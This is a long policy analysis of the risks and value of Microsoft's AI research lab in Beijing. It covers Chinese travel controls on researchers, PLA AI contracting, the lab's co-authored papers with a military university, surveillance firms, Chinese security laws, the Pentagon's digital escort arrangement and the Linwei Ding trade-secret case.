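Chinese officials have begun to control the travel of leading AI researchers, which could stop an American company from moving its staff abroad. The first known case was at DeepSeek, where employees started handing in their passports in 2025, soon after the R1 model made the company famous. Officials were also warning leading AI entrepreneurs not to visit the United States. The officials feared that researchers would reveal technical information, or that the US government would detain executives to gain leverage.

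In May 2026 government agencies extended the controls to private firms such as Alibaba, requiring people who do advanced AI work there to get official approval for foreign trips, according to anonymous sources in Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). Employers collect these workers' passports, and The Next Web notes that they sometimes present this as company policy and sometimes as government guidance. By late September some executives' spouses and children also needed permission, even for short trips. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a later Bloomberg report, adds that Beijing plans to extend the requirement to more people.

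It is unclear whether these informal controls apply to Chinese employees of foreign companies. The reports name Chinese companies, and *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) describes the people affected as working for domestic firms. But officials appear to select individuals by the strategic importance of their work, and a senior researcher at Microsoft might meet that test. The controls seem to have been aimed at Chinese companies, but nothing in how they work would stop Beijing from extending them to foreign ones.

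A formal regulation that took effect on 15 September 2026 covers Chinese citizens who work at American labs in China. Under Article 4, the commerce ministry and other central government departments may stop a Chinese citizen from leaving if that person has broken rules such as those on exporting technology, and if this may endanger China's industrial or technological security. The text, translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), makes no exception for people who work for foreign companies, so a Chinese citizen at Microsoft Research Asia can be stopped from leaving on the same grounds as one at Alibaba.

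Zhou (2026) points out in *China's new exit and entry regulation* that a ban for breaking technology rules has no fixed time limit. Bans on the article's other grounds last between six months and three years. Officials must normally give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision, but they can skip this if doing so might affect national security or a criminal investigation.

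Chinese officials deny that the regulation restricts ordinary travel. The immigration agency told the state-run Global Times that study and business trips would continue as before (*New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won't restrict normal activities*, 2026). In the same article, an unnamed professor at a police university said that officials must find both a violation and a possible danger to security. The lawyers Song and Guan agree in *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841* (2026) that a person's occupation or employer is not enough for a ban.

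This reading fits the text, but it is only partly reassuring. The informal controls at Alibaba and DeepSeek seem to depend on a person's job, but they began before the regulation existed. Reuters' *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026) quotes a Taiwanese official who thinks the new rules "legalize" border practices that previously had no legal basis. Taiwan's government is not neutral on the subject, but the order of events supports its view.

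Song and Guan also advise companies to be particularly careful with AI researchers, employees who join a competitor abroad and the relocation of a core team. A company could break the rules without sending anyone a file, because information can also cross the border through cloud storage, remote access or a conversation.

Suppose Microsoft wants to move a Chinese specialist in speech synthesis from Beijing to Vancouver. The specialist's job alone would not justify a ban under Article 4, but China has restricted exports of some speech synthesis technology since 2020. If the specialist took unpublished work on that technology to Canada without the necessary licence, the commerce ministry could treat this as a violation and block the next trip. Microsoft's ownership of the work might not help, because the export rules concern technology that leaves China. The company would probably ask its lawyers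 to review the project first, and a cautious manager might transfer someone else.

The regulation could also affect the lab's managers. In a 2026 survey that ITIF cites, 93 percent of technology and research-intensive American companies in China said Chinese nationals made up at least three-quarters of their top management there.

### How travel and visa rules change the lab's value

American visa policy has also made it harder for Chinese researchers to move to the United States. In 2020 President Trump barred graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support military-civil fusion, and President Biden kept the ban. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the country, initially for twelve months. A company might pay that for a famous scientist but would be much less likely to pay it for a promising graduate whose ability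 it could not yet judge.

A company with a lab in Beijing can get round such obstacles by employing the graduate in China, which requires no American visa. After a year it can also apply to transfer the graduate on an L-1 visa, which is for managers and staff with specialised knowledge from a company's foreign offices. The L-1 has no annual cap, and the H-1B fee does not apply to it. Tighter limits on H-1B visas therefore make a foreign lab more valuable both for employing people abroad and for bringing them to the United States. The lab helps less with students whom the 2020 ban excludes, since Microsoft has its own rule against hiring from universities with military links.

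Chinese travel controls make the transfers harder. If Beijing applied them fully to foreign companies, Microsoft could still employ researchers in China but could no longer count on moving them to Seattle or Vancouver, which would mostly close ITIF's offramp. Defenders could then argue for keeping the lab because it would be one of the few ways for an American company to work with these people at all. Critics could reply that Microsoft would be paying to train people who could leave it only for a Chinese employer or a university in China.

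As long as the informal controls apply mainly to Chinese companies, they may help Microsoft recruit. A researcher who joins DeepSeek may have to hand over their passport, while one at Microsoft can probably still attend a conference in Vancouver or apply for a job there. Crozier thought opportunities abroad had helped keep staff, and these should matter more when local competitors cannot offer them. Microsoft could lose this advantage quickly, because Beijing has already extended its controls several times since 2025.

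Bloomberg's September report, as summarised by InternetUA, suggests that the controls may force ambitious researchers to choose early in their careers between staying in China and leaving. Those who expect to become important enough to be restricted have a reason to leave while they are still students. American universities and labs outside China would gain the most, if the students could get visas. A lab in Beijing would mainly attract those who had decided to stay or who hoped to put off the decision for a few years.

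## Can a ban on military and police partnerships hold?

Microsoft already bars its Beijing lab from hiring or working with people from universities linked to the Chinese military. Congress could make this rule law and extend it to the police. Such a ban is easy to apply to an army academy, but much harder to apply to China's many civilian universities where a few professors do some work for the army. It also would not stop a researcher from leaving the lab for a police supplier, or a supplier from reading the lab's papers.

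### Who does AI work for the Chinese military

President Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping has made it an important part of defence policy. The aim is to let the People's Liberation Army (PLA) draw on civilian science and to make the old state arms companies compete with newer firms. Chinese officials now use the term less in public, although their goals seem unchanged.

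The army's own purchasing records give the best public picture of how this works. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. They then looked closely at the 338 organisations that had won at least two:

- State-owned companies won the largest contracts, worth about $750,000 on average. The leading ones are long-established makers of weapons and military electronics.
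- The "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of universities with close ties to the arms industry, won 114 contracts. Beihang University in Beijing and the Harbin Institute of Technology belong to this group.
- The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes won 92.
- Civilian universities won contracts too, including 15 for Shanghai Jiao Tong University and seven for Tsinghua University.
- Companies that do not report any state ownership made up 243 of the 338 suppliers and won 764 contracts. Two-thirds of these companies are less than about fifteen years old.

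The state also funds national laboratories inside universities and institutes, which can serve civilian and military customers at the same time. The Academy's Institute of Automation, which specialises in computer vision and robots, runs such laboratories. It has partners abroad, holds patents on air combat algorithms and won five of the army contracts. A Microsoft researcher in Beijing could easily meet its staff at a conference without knowing which of them do military work.

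Some civilian universities are open about their military work. Axios' *The devil's bargain for AI companies working in China* (2018) reported that You Zheng, a vice-president of Tsinghua, gave a speech that year on how the university would develop AI for military use. Shanghai Jiao Tong's army projects include tracking fast-moving targets and designing underwater drones, according to OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*.

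These records do not show that most Chinese AI scholars work for the army. The average contract for a university or institute was worth about $160,000, so fifteen contracts would occupy perhaps a few dozen people at a university as large as Shanghai Jiao Tong. McFaul and colleagues could count only public contracts, and any secret ones would add to that number. The researchers also cannot tell how far the fusion policy caused the pattern they found.

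### The papers with the National University of Defense Technology

The clearest case of an American lab working with Chinese military researchers involves the National University of Defense Technology in Changsha. The university belongs to the armed forces and answers to the Central Military Commission, China's highest military body. In April 2019 the Financial Times revealed that Microsoft Research Asia staff had written three papers with the university's researchers, all published between March and November 2018. The Irish Times republished the story as *Microsoft worked with Chinese military university on AI*.

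The paper that caused the most concern, *Faces as Lighting Probes via Unsupervised Deep Highlight Extraction* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), describes a way to work out the lighting around a person from a single photograph of their face. Oily skin reflects light a little like a mirrored ball, so the shiny spots on a face carry information about nearby lamps and windows, including those behind the camera.

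The method first uses a neural network to separate the shine on a face from the face's own colour. Photographs of the shine alone are very hard to get, so the team trained the network on computer-generated faces and then refined it on groups of photographs of the same celebrity. The network can learn from these groups because the underlying colour of a face should stay the same from one picture to the next, so whatever changes is probably shine or lighting. The program then traces each reflection from the skin back to the direction the light came from, and sharpens the blurred result into a map of the surroundings.

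Yi and colleagues wanted to make virtual hats and toys look more realistic in selfies. Pedro Domingos, a professor of AI at the University of Washington, told the Financial Times that an intelligence agency with pictures of someone could also use the research to learn things about where they were taken that the person did not realise they were revealing.

That is possible, but an agency would not have learned much from the method. In one test with three faces in the same photograph, it located two lamps to within about half a metre. An analyst might learn that a room had two lamps or a large window on the left, which could help confirm a suspected location but would rarely reveal an unknown one.

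Of the paper's four authors, one worked at Microsoft in Beijing and one at Simon Fraser University in Canada. The other two listed both Simon Fraser and the Chinese military university, and one of them had a Chinese government scholarship. A Canadian research council funded the work. Closing Microsoft's lab would therefore not have cut these two off from Western computer vision research, since they were already affiliated with a Canadian university.

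The Financial Times also mentioned research on machine reading, which enables computers to understand text. *Read + Verify* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2018) fits that description. Four of its authors were from the military university and two were from Microsoft Research Asia. It describes a program that searches a passage for the answer to a question, checks whether the passage supports that answer, and gives no answer if it doesn't. The program achieved the best score at the time on a public test.

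Elsa Kania, an expert on Chinese military technology at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said that machine reading could help China censor text on a large scale. This is a fair concern about the field as a whole, but censors mostly need to sort millions of messages into allowed and forbidden, which is a rather different skill from declining to answer unanswerable questions.

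Microsoft replied that its researchers do fundamental research with leading scholars from around the world, and that the work complied with American and local law and was published so that everyone could benefit. Its legal claim was probably right. The Commerce Department had put the military university on the Entity List in 2015 over its supercomputers, but published research is largely exempt from the list's restrictions.

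Other experts were divided. Helena Legarda of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, told Hong Kong Free Press (2019) that the methods "could very well be contributing" to the repression of minorities in Xinjiang, a region in China's far west. Andy Chun, a computer scientist in Hong Kong, replied in effect that anyone in the world could reproduce the results. Yu Zhou, who studies China's technology industry at Vassar College, added that the lab tends to choose long-term problems with no immediate application.

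Nobody has publicly shown that the army or police used either method. The stronger objection is that the people from the military university may have gained tacit knowledge from their Microsoft co-authors, and Microsoft's point about openness does not address this. The company also ran "tech clubs" for students at the military university, Beihang and a university in Harbin, which gave it more contact with young military researchers.

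American universities had similar ties. A second Financial Times investigation that month, *Western AI researchers partnered with Chinese surveillance firms* (Murgia and Shepherd, 2019), found at least nine papers that academics at prestigious American institutions had written with Chinese surveillance suppliers or institutions with military links. Four of the American authors listed Google as an affiliation, though three said they had done the work wholly outside Google or partly before joining it. A ban that covered only labs in China would have missed most or all of these papers.

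### Megvii and the police in Xinjiang

The lab's research reached the Chinese police mainly through people and published methods. Megvii, the facial recognition company that hired two of the ResNet authors, is the best example. In October 2019 the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List with seven other companies and twenty police bodies in Xinjiang, including a police college. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) cites their part in the repression, mass detention and high-tech surveillance of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities.

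SenseTime and Yitu were on the same list. Like Megvii, each had a founder or research head who had spent time at Microsoft Research Asia. Three of the eight companies is a high share for one lab of a few hundred people, but this does not mean that the lab taught them surveillance.

The evidence against Megvii itself is mixed. In May 2019 Human Rights Watch reported that a police app in Xinjiang used the company's software to check faces. Megvii objected, and Human Rights Watch corrected its report after confirming that the code in the app did not work and that Megvii seemed not to have collaborated on it.

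A document that emerged the following year is harder to dismiss. *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020), by the video surveillance trade publication IPVM, describes a confidential January 2018 test report on Huawei's website. Huawei had tested Megvii's face recognition software on its own equipment, and the software had passed the test for a function called "Uyghur alert". Huawei told IPVM that this was only a test and that nobody had used the system in the real world. Megvii denied designing products to label ethnic groups but would not discuss the document on the record. The report shows that the software could produce these alerts in 2018, but not where the police used it.

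Megvii did not need a partnership with Microsoft to build such a system. It could hire former members of the lab and read the ResNet paper. The Dispatch's *Microsoft, China, and the Future of Artificial Intelligence* reports that Megvii also trained its software on a public Microsoft database of faces. This was probably MS-Celeb-1M, the collection of celebrity photographs that Yi and colleagues used. A Microsoft team in the United States assembled it, so neither a partnership ban nor closing the Beijing lab would have kept it from Megvii.

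### Products that American companies sold to the police

Most of the documented American help to the Chinese police came from sales. Kang (2025), in *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick*, reports an Associated Press investigation which found that American companies had sold billions of dollars of technology to Chinese police, government bodies and surveillance companies over 25 years. The investigation drew on leaked emails, government blueprints, thousands of purchasing records and more than 100 interviews.

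The most detailed case is against IBM. In 2009 it worked with Huadi, a state-owned defence contractor, on the "Golden Shield", China's main national policing system. A Shanghai company later sold the Chinese police IBM's i2 software, which looks for connections between people. IBM called any such dealings "old, stale interactions" and said it had suspended business with Huadi in 2019.

The investigation also found that Xinjiang's police were using Microsoft software by 2009 and that Chinese police laboratories bought Microsoft products to store genetic data. The company told the Associated Press it had found no evidence that it "knowingly sold technology to the military or police" for updates to the Golden Shield. The word "knowingly" means this statement does not rule out sales through resellers, which are common in China.

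The investigation contains little about research labs. The closest thing to one it describes is the "IBM Institute for Electronic Governance Innovation", which IBM set up in Beijing in December 2009 while its executives were courting Chinese officials. The institute was probably there mostly to win government customers, though its name suggests research.

A ban that covers only research partnerships would let Microsoft keep selling software to government agencies. AsiaOne's *Microsoft retreats in China* (2026) describes how some of these agencies adopted a special Chinese edition of Windows 10. If the aim is to reduce American help to the Chinese police, controls on sales would probably achieve more than controls on the lab. American sales have fallen a great deal since 2019, but Kang found that Nvidia and Intel chips were still critical to Chinese policing systems in 2025.

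### Does everything reach the army?

Some American officials have gone further and claimed that the Chinese military will use whatever these labs do in China. If they are right, a ban on partnerships would be pointless. In June 2018 Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, said that anything going on in Google's Beijing centre was "going to be used by the military" because of military-civil fusion. Axios reported the remark and got no reply from Google.

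General Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made his remark about Google's indirect help the following March, in testimony to a Senate committee. CBS News' *Top US General* quotes him going further at the same hearing and calling it "more of a direct benefit". The Office of Senator Hawley's *In Exchange with Hawley, Chair of Joint Chiefs Declares Google Providing* (2019) presents the senator's exchange with Dunford at that hearing as confirmation of direct help. IEEE Spectrum's *Pentagon Warns Silicon Valley About Aiding Chinese Military* records that President Trump repeated the charge on Twitter.

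The Daily Beast's *U.S. Must Put a Ban on Google Helping China* quotes Google's answer, "We are not working with the Chinese military." Both sides may have been right, since a company can help an army without working with it. But neither Work nor Dunford named a project, a person or a technology. They may have known of secret evidence, though Work had left the Pentagon by then and offered a general argument about Chinese policy.

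Taken literally, Work's claim is almost certainly false, because most of what any research lab produces is never used. A more reasonable version is that the army could use anything it wanted from the lab. This is true of published research wherever the lab is, but for unpublished research it depends on whether the Chinese state can get it from the lab through pressure or theft, which a ban on partnerships would not prevent.

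Suppose the PLA deploys a drone that recognises vehicles, and an engineer finds a residual network in the software of a captured one. This would be almost no evidence that Microsoft Research Asia had helped the army directly, since people all over the world have used such networks since 2015. The case would be much stronger if the software contained unpublished code from the lab, or if lab staff had adapted the network to aerial pictures at the army's request. Payments from a military body would also be good evidence, as would emails showing that army engineers had the method months before everyone else.

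The papers with the military university fall somewhere between these cases. Microsoft's staff worked directly with military researchers, which goes beyond general diffusion, but the known results were public and had civilian purposes. Megvii looks more like a case of diffusion, though it involved people as well as methods.

Researchers may be able to gather more evidence of this kind from army contract notices, which identify suppliers. They could check how many of those companies employ former lab staff in senior technical jobs, and compare them with similar companies that sell nothing to the army. A large difference would support the critics, though the lab may just have hired people whom everyone wanted.

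### Screening one student

Suppose a doctoral student at East China Normal University in Shanghai applies for an internship at Microsoft's lab there, on a project to teach computers to label objects in photographs. The university is civilian, but it won five of the army contracts that McFaul and colleagues found, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles understand their surroundings. Suppose also that the student's supervisor leads the army project and the student has never worked on it.

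The Entity List probably would not stop the application, because most of the universities and institutes in the contract data were not under American sanctions. Even a listing would not forbid the hire, just as it did not for the intern in the plant-disease project. The American visa ban of 2020 would not apply either, because the internship is in Shanghai.

Microsoft might next consult the China Defence Universities Tracker, a public database from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra. The tracker rates more than 150 Chinese institutions by their military ties, but it rated East China Normal University "low risk". Of the 51 universities with at least two army AI contracts, it rated 29 "high" or "very high" risk and 14 "medium" or "low", and it left out eight. A ban on universities in the two highest categories would therefore have missed 22 of the 51, or 43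 percent. The institute announced an update in August 2025, and newer ratings may catch some of these universities.

Somebody at Microsoft who read the contract notices would find the university's military or police ties, but the notices might not identify the supervisor. The most reliable check would be to ask the student who their supervisor is and who funds the supervisor's research, then compare the answers with the acknowledgements in the supervisor's papers.

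The table compares this student with one from the National University of Defense Technology.

| Check | Student from the military university | Student with an army-funded supervisor at a civilian university |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | University is listed, but hiring is legal | Probably no match |
| Australian tracker | Match | Rated "low risk" |
| Microsoft's own ban | Match | Depends on what counts as a military link |
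| Army contract notices | Not needed | Match for the university, perhaps not for the supervisor |
| Questions about the supervisor's funding | Match | Match if the answer is honest |

Microsoft could avoid this work by refusing everyone from any university with an army contract, but that would exclude students from Tsinghua and Shanghai Jiao Tong, two of the best sources of AI talent in China. A ban based on the tracker's top two categories would also exclude Tsinghua's students, because the tracker rates the university "very high risk". If the lab could not hire from such universities, it would lose much of its reason for being in Beijing.

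American universities have already faced this choice. In September 2024, a House committee report criticised Shanghai Jiao Tong and Tsinghua for their defence ties. The University of Michigan then ended its partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong, and the University of California, Berkeley ended one with Tsinghua. CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* quotes Sam Bresnick, a researcher on the contract study, who sees "a lot of momentum toward the sledgehammer approach because it's easy".

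A ban applied to supervisors and research groups would be more precise. The lab could reject this student and accept another from the same department whose supervisor works on medical images. The lab would need Chinese-speaking staff to check funding and repeat the checks as grants changed. A supervisor who knew the rule could leave the army contract off a website or put a colleague's name on the application.

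Checking can also be risky in China. In 2023 Chinese police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for its clients, and detained five employees. A Microsoft employee who kept files on which professors work for the army might attract similar police attention. Someone outside China could probably do the research more safely using public records, although Chinese authorities have been blocking foreign access to some of them.

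### What a ban can stop

A well-run ban could have prevented Microsoft's papers with the military university by ruling out the co-authors. It could also have closed the tech clubs and kept the university's students out of the lab. It could stop Microsoft from taking army or police money for research, though there is no public sign that the lab has done so. These limits are worthwhile, and the lab would lose little if they applied only to military institutions and to research groups with military or police funding.

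Companies are harder to cover than universities because they change. In 2018 MIT was working with the speech recognition company iFlytek, which, like Megvii, was on the Entity List a year later. In 2021 iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in a subsidiary, iFlytek Digital, to buyers that included the subsidiary's own executives. iFlytek Digital won 20 army AI contracts in 2023 and 2024, more than any other company without declared state ownership. A ban that covered only iFlytek and companies it owns would miss iFlytek Digital, so a useful rule would also have to depend on who runs a partner and who used to own it.

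The ban would not stop researchers from later taking jobs with military or police suppliers. Microsoft could add a clause to its contracts that forbids senior researchers to do so for a time. Chinese law allows such clauses for up to two years and requires the employer to pay the former employee while they last. That might delay a move to a company like Megvii until some of the researcher's inside knowledge was out of date. It would do little to keep the researcher's general skills from such a company, and a court in Beijing might be reluctant to enforce a clause that kept a Chinese scientist from military work.

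The ban also cannot control who reads a published method. Microsoft's limit on facial recognition research does more to address this, but restricting research by subject works only where the harmful use is easy to foresee. In 2015, a reviewer looking for police technology would have had little reason to stop ResNet because the method was so general.

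## Can the Chinese state get at what is inside a lab?

A ban on military partners would not prevent the Chinese state from taking a lab's unpublished code or know-how. It could order the company or an employee to hand material over. It could also hack the lab's computers, recruit or threaten someone on the staff, or use an account in Beijing to get into the parent company's systems elsewhere.

No theft from an American AI research lab in China has been publicly documented. A January 2024 New York Times article, reproduced by tech4sn, called the risks at Microsoft Research Asia "hypothetical". It said that China might hack or infiltrate the lab, and that researchers might leave for companies close to the government. People had already left for such companies, including Megvii.

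The lack of a known case is mildly reassuring. Microsoft has run the lab for 28 years, and a large theft would probably have led to a lawsuit or a leak to the press. But companies rarely announce such losses, and Chinese intelligence agencies keep their orders secret. There is also less to steal from a lab that publishes most of its work.

### Orders under Chinese law

Critics most often cite the National Intelligence Law of June 2017. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence agencies in accordance with [the] law" (English wording from a Canadian committee hearing, recorded by openparliament.ca). The agencies may also demand "necessary support, assistance or cooperation" from any organisation or citizen, according to a summary of the law in Du and Yu (2020). A Microsoft subsidiary registered in Beijing is an organisation in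 China, even though its parent company is American.

Article 7 also requires people to keep secret any intelligence work they know about. If an officer approached a researcher at the lab, the researcher might break the law by telling Microsoft.

Other laws give officials more ordinary reasons to ask for data. Under the 2021 Data Security Law, organisations must cooperate when the police or state security need data to protect national security or investigate a crime. The law also forbids companies to give data stored in China to a foreign court or police force without the Chinese government's permission, which could hinder an American investigation after a suspected theft. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC) warned American companies about these laws in *Safeguarding Our Future* (2023), which notes that Beijing can use the Data Security Law to "control or deny cross-border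 data transfers".

The counter-espionage law requires all enterprises to "guard against and stop espionage", according to the English text in China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2023). Under the 2014 version, which China Justice Observer summarises, people and organisations had to give investigators honest information and evidence. The 2023 revision keeps this duty and widens the definition of espionage, which used to cover state secrets and intelligence, to include any documents, data or items related to national security, a phrase the law does not define.

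State security officers who suspect a researcher of sending sensitive data abroad could ask the lab for everything on the team's server. The company would not be allowed to refuse, and the officers would leave with months of unpublished code. This could happen even if their suspicion were sincere, and without anyone invoking the intelligence law.

Under the revised Company Law, in force since July 2024, a company with 300 or more employees must have an employee representative on its board of directors, unless it has a supervisory board that already includes one. A lab of 200 people would be too small for this requirement if it were a separate company, but could be covered as part of a larger Microsoft subsidiary. Since well before the revision, the law has also required companies to provide "necessary conditions" for the activities of Communist Party organisations. Party rules call for such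 an organisation wherever at least three Party members work.

The Company Law's provisions on employee directors and Party organisations give no one a legal right to see research files. An employee director reads the subsidiary's board papers, which are unlikely to describe how a model works. A Party organisation in a foreign company may do little more than hold meetings, though its secretary would know which colleagues are members and could pass on a request from outside. The Company Law therefore adds much less to the risk than the security laws do.

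### How far the laws oblige a company

Lawyers and intelligence officials disagree about what the intelligence law means for companies. Murray Scot Tanner, an American analyst of Chinese security policy, gave an early version of the broad reading in Lawfare in 2017, when he saw signs that the drafters wanted to move from intelligence "defense" to "offense" by giving Chinese companies, and in some cases foreign ones, a duty to help gather intelligence. NCSC was more definite in its 2023 summary. It treated the duty as applying to American companies and warned that the law may force their Chinese employees to help, though it also told readers not to rely on the summary as legal analysis.

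The narrower reading rests on the words "in accordance with [the] law". Another article requires intelligence agencies to respect the rights of individuals and organisations. The law sets no penalty for failing to help under Article 7, although people who obstruct intelligence work can be detained for up to 15 days. Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications company with an obvious interest in the narrower reading, relied on a similar argument in 2018. It gave American regulators a statement from Chinese lawyers that the government could not order it to put back doors in its equipment.

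The exact wording of China's 2017 intelligence law probably matters less than either side suggests. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* describes the law as the first official authorisation of intelligence work in the People's Republic, but China's intelligence services evidently operated without one long before 2017. Jeremy Daum, who studies Chinese law at Yale, told ProPublica that people and companies in China could hardly refuse if the police or security forces asked them directly.

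It is less certain whether officials would make such a request to Microsoft. A formal order to the subsidiary would soon reach lawyers in Redmond. It could lead Microsoft to close the lab and deter the other foreign research centres that Beijing is trying to attract. Quietly approaching one Chinese employee carries much less risk of either outcome.

Microsoft's best protection against a legal order is to keep valuable material out of China. Officials can seize a server in Beijing, but they cannot make the subsidiary hand over files stored abroad that nobody there can open. If Beijing staff can log in to a server in Seattle, however, officials can order them to do so.

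### Hacking

Chinese hackers can steal American technology without a legal order or a lab in China. Andrew Lohn, who leads CSET's research on AI and cybersecurity, told a congressional commission that the Operation Aurora attacks took intellectual property from large American technology companies in 2009 (Lohn 2026, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*). He thinks China's reasons to steal AI have grown. Some of the strongest American models are not on sale to the public, so a foreign government cannot learn what they can do by trying them.

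In July 2025, Chinese state-backed hackers broke into organisations through SharePoint, a Microsoft program for sharing documents. ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to maintain the program. There is no public evidence that any of those engineers helped the hackers.

A lab in Beijing is in some ways easier to attack than one in Seattle, because the state controls the local telephone and internet networks and its agents could enter the building at night. Encryption and strong login checks reduce this danger. Lohn attributes most major intrusions to simple lapses, such as default passwords or missing two-factor authentication. A company as large as Microsoft should be able to avoid these in a single office.

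A Chinese rule from 2021 could help hackers in another way. NCSC reads it as requiring every company with operations in China to report security flaws in its software to the authorities, and barring the company from sharing them abroad until officials have assessed them. If a Beijing team used AI to search Windows for flaws, Chinese officials could learn about a flaw before Microsoft's engineers in Redmond did. Microsoft can avoid this by doing its security research outside China.

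### Pressure on staff and recruitment

Daum said an intelligence service could place one of its own officers in a job at a company or question people who already work there. Daum was talking about Microsoft's engineers in China, but both methods would work at a research lab.

Lohn says the Chinese government also uses rewards, such as the Thousand Talents Program, which offers money and jobs to scientists who move to China, and threats, such as Operation Fox Hunt, a campaign to make people return from abroad. Fox Hunt is weak evidence about AI researchers because it has mostly targeted fugitives and political opponents. Thousand Talents is more relevant, but accepting a job is legal, and a scientist who does so may take nothing except experience.

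The Chinese state can threaten Chinese employees in Beijing more easily than their colleagues in Vancouver. Those in Beijing live under Chinese law with their families nearby, and officials already restrict the travel of some AI researchers. A researcher who refused to help officials could lose a passport or a future university post, and Microsoft could do little to protect them.

The usual safeguard is to let employees open only the files their project needs and to record what they copy. This can expose someone who downloads a thousand documents in a night, but not a researcher who explains a failed experiment to an officer, so it protects code much better than tacit knowledge. Microsoft also has no reliable way to learn which employees have had such a conversation, because they have a duty to keep it secret.

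### The Pentagon's cloud

The best-documented case of access through Microsoft's network is the "digital escort" arrangement, under which engineers in China helped maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems. These systems held information just below the classified level, including material that directly supports military operations. The government describes the possible effect of losing such data as "catastrophic".

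In July 2025, ProPublica described how the work was done. An engineer in China told an escort in the United States what needed doing, such as updating a firewall or fixing a fault. The escort, who had a security clearance, copied the engineer's commands into the Pentagon's system. Many escorts did not know enough about the technology to recognise a harmful command. A former Microsoft engineer said that if a file called "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious, the escorts "would have no idea".

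Microsoft answered that its foreign workers had no direct access to customers' data or systems. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped develop the arrangement, added that the company or the government would learn of problems from detailed logs. Logs help investigators afterwards, but an escort who doesn't understand a command can't judge whether to stop it before it runs.

Microsoft also said it had told the government about the arrangement. ProPublica later obtained a security plan the company had submitted to the Defense Department and found that it did not mention operations in China or foreign engineers.

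Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work within days of the first story. In August the Pentagon sent the company a "letter of concern" and ordered an outside audit. It also began investigating whether the employees in China had put anything harmful in the code, ProPublica reported. The letter was mild, since it did not threaten Microsoft's contracts. Microsoft had also used engineers in China on systems for the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments, and suggested that it would stop doing so.

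In September 2025 the Pentagon limited work on its cloud to people from "non-adversarial countries". Escorts who supervise other foreign workers must now understand the technology involved, and the logs must record the countries of origin of both escort and worker, according to ProPublica. That December's defence law made the exclusion of China permanent and extended it to indirect access. It also required the defence secretary to brief Congress on the changes by June 2026 and annually for three years after that.

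Moving staff out of China would free them from this exclusion only if it depends on residence rather than nationality. ProPublica describes it as applying to people based in China and other adversarial countries, while GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* describes it as applying to those countries' citizens. If citizenship is the test, a Chinese engineer who moved to Vancouver still could not do this work.

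The case proves that a dangerous opening existed, but no public finding shows that an engineer in China used it to steal data or plant code. In December 2025, the Pentagon did not answer ProPublica's questions about the progress of its inquiries.

None of this involved Microsoft Research Asia. The people involved were support engineers, who kept live systems running for customers. Researchers invent methods and test them on their own data, so they do not need access to a customer's servers. Closing the lab would not have ended the escort arrangement, which Microsoft ended without having to change anything at the lab.

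The case is still relevant to how Microsoft might supervise a lab. Microsoft could let researchers in Beijing access an important model only through a colleague in Redmond, but this rule would work only if the colleague understood their code and had time to read it. People with that skill are expensive, and Microsoft did not provide enough of them even for the Pentagon.

### Theft without a lab in China

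People who want to keep the labs can argue that China can steal American AI without them. Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in the United States in May 2019. Three years later, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was trying to hire him, he began copying documents about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. Prosecutors said he pasted the text into a note-taking program on a company laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. Google had closed its Beijing AI centre before the thefts began, so the closure did not prevent them.

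A jury in San Francisco convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Economic espionage requires intending the theft to benefit a foreign government, or knowing that it will. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* described the thefts as benefiting China. Ding's lawyer argued that he had "intended to do stuff that he never actually did", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

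In August the judge threw out all seven espionage counts because there was too little evidence about the Chinese government, but upheld the trade secret counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

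On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The targets included five Chinese organisations (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

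The Ding case shows that one employee in California can take thousands of pages of AI secrets. It is poor evidence about the Chinese state, because a court examined that question and found the proof insufficient. Some commentators still call Ding a convicted spy, but that description is out of date.

Chinese developers can also copy a model without entering an American company's computers. In a method called distillation, they send the model a very large number of questions and train their own model to imitate the answers. Lohn told the commission that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all accused Chinese developers of this. In April 2026 it was unclear whether distillation broke American laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage, and senators had just introduced a bill against it.

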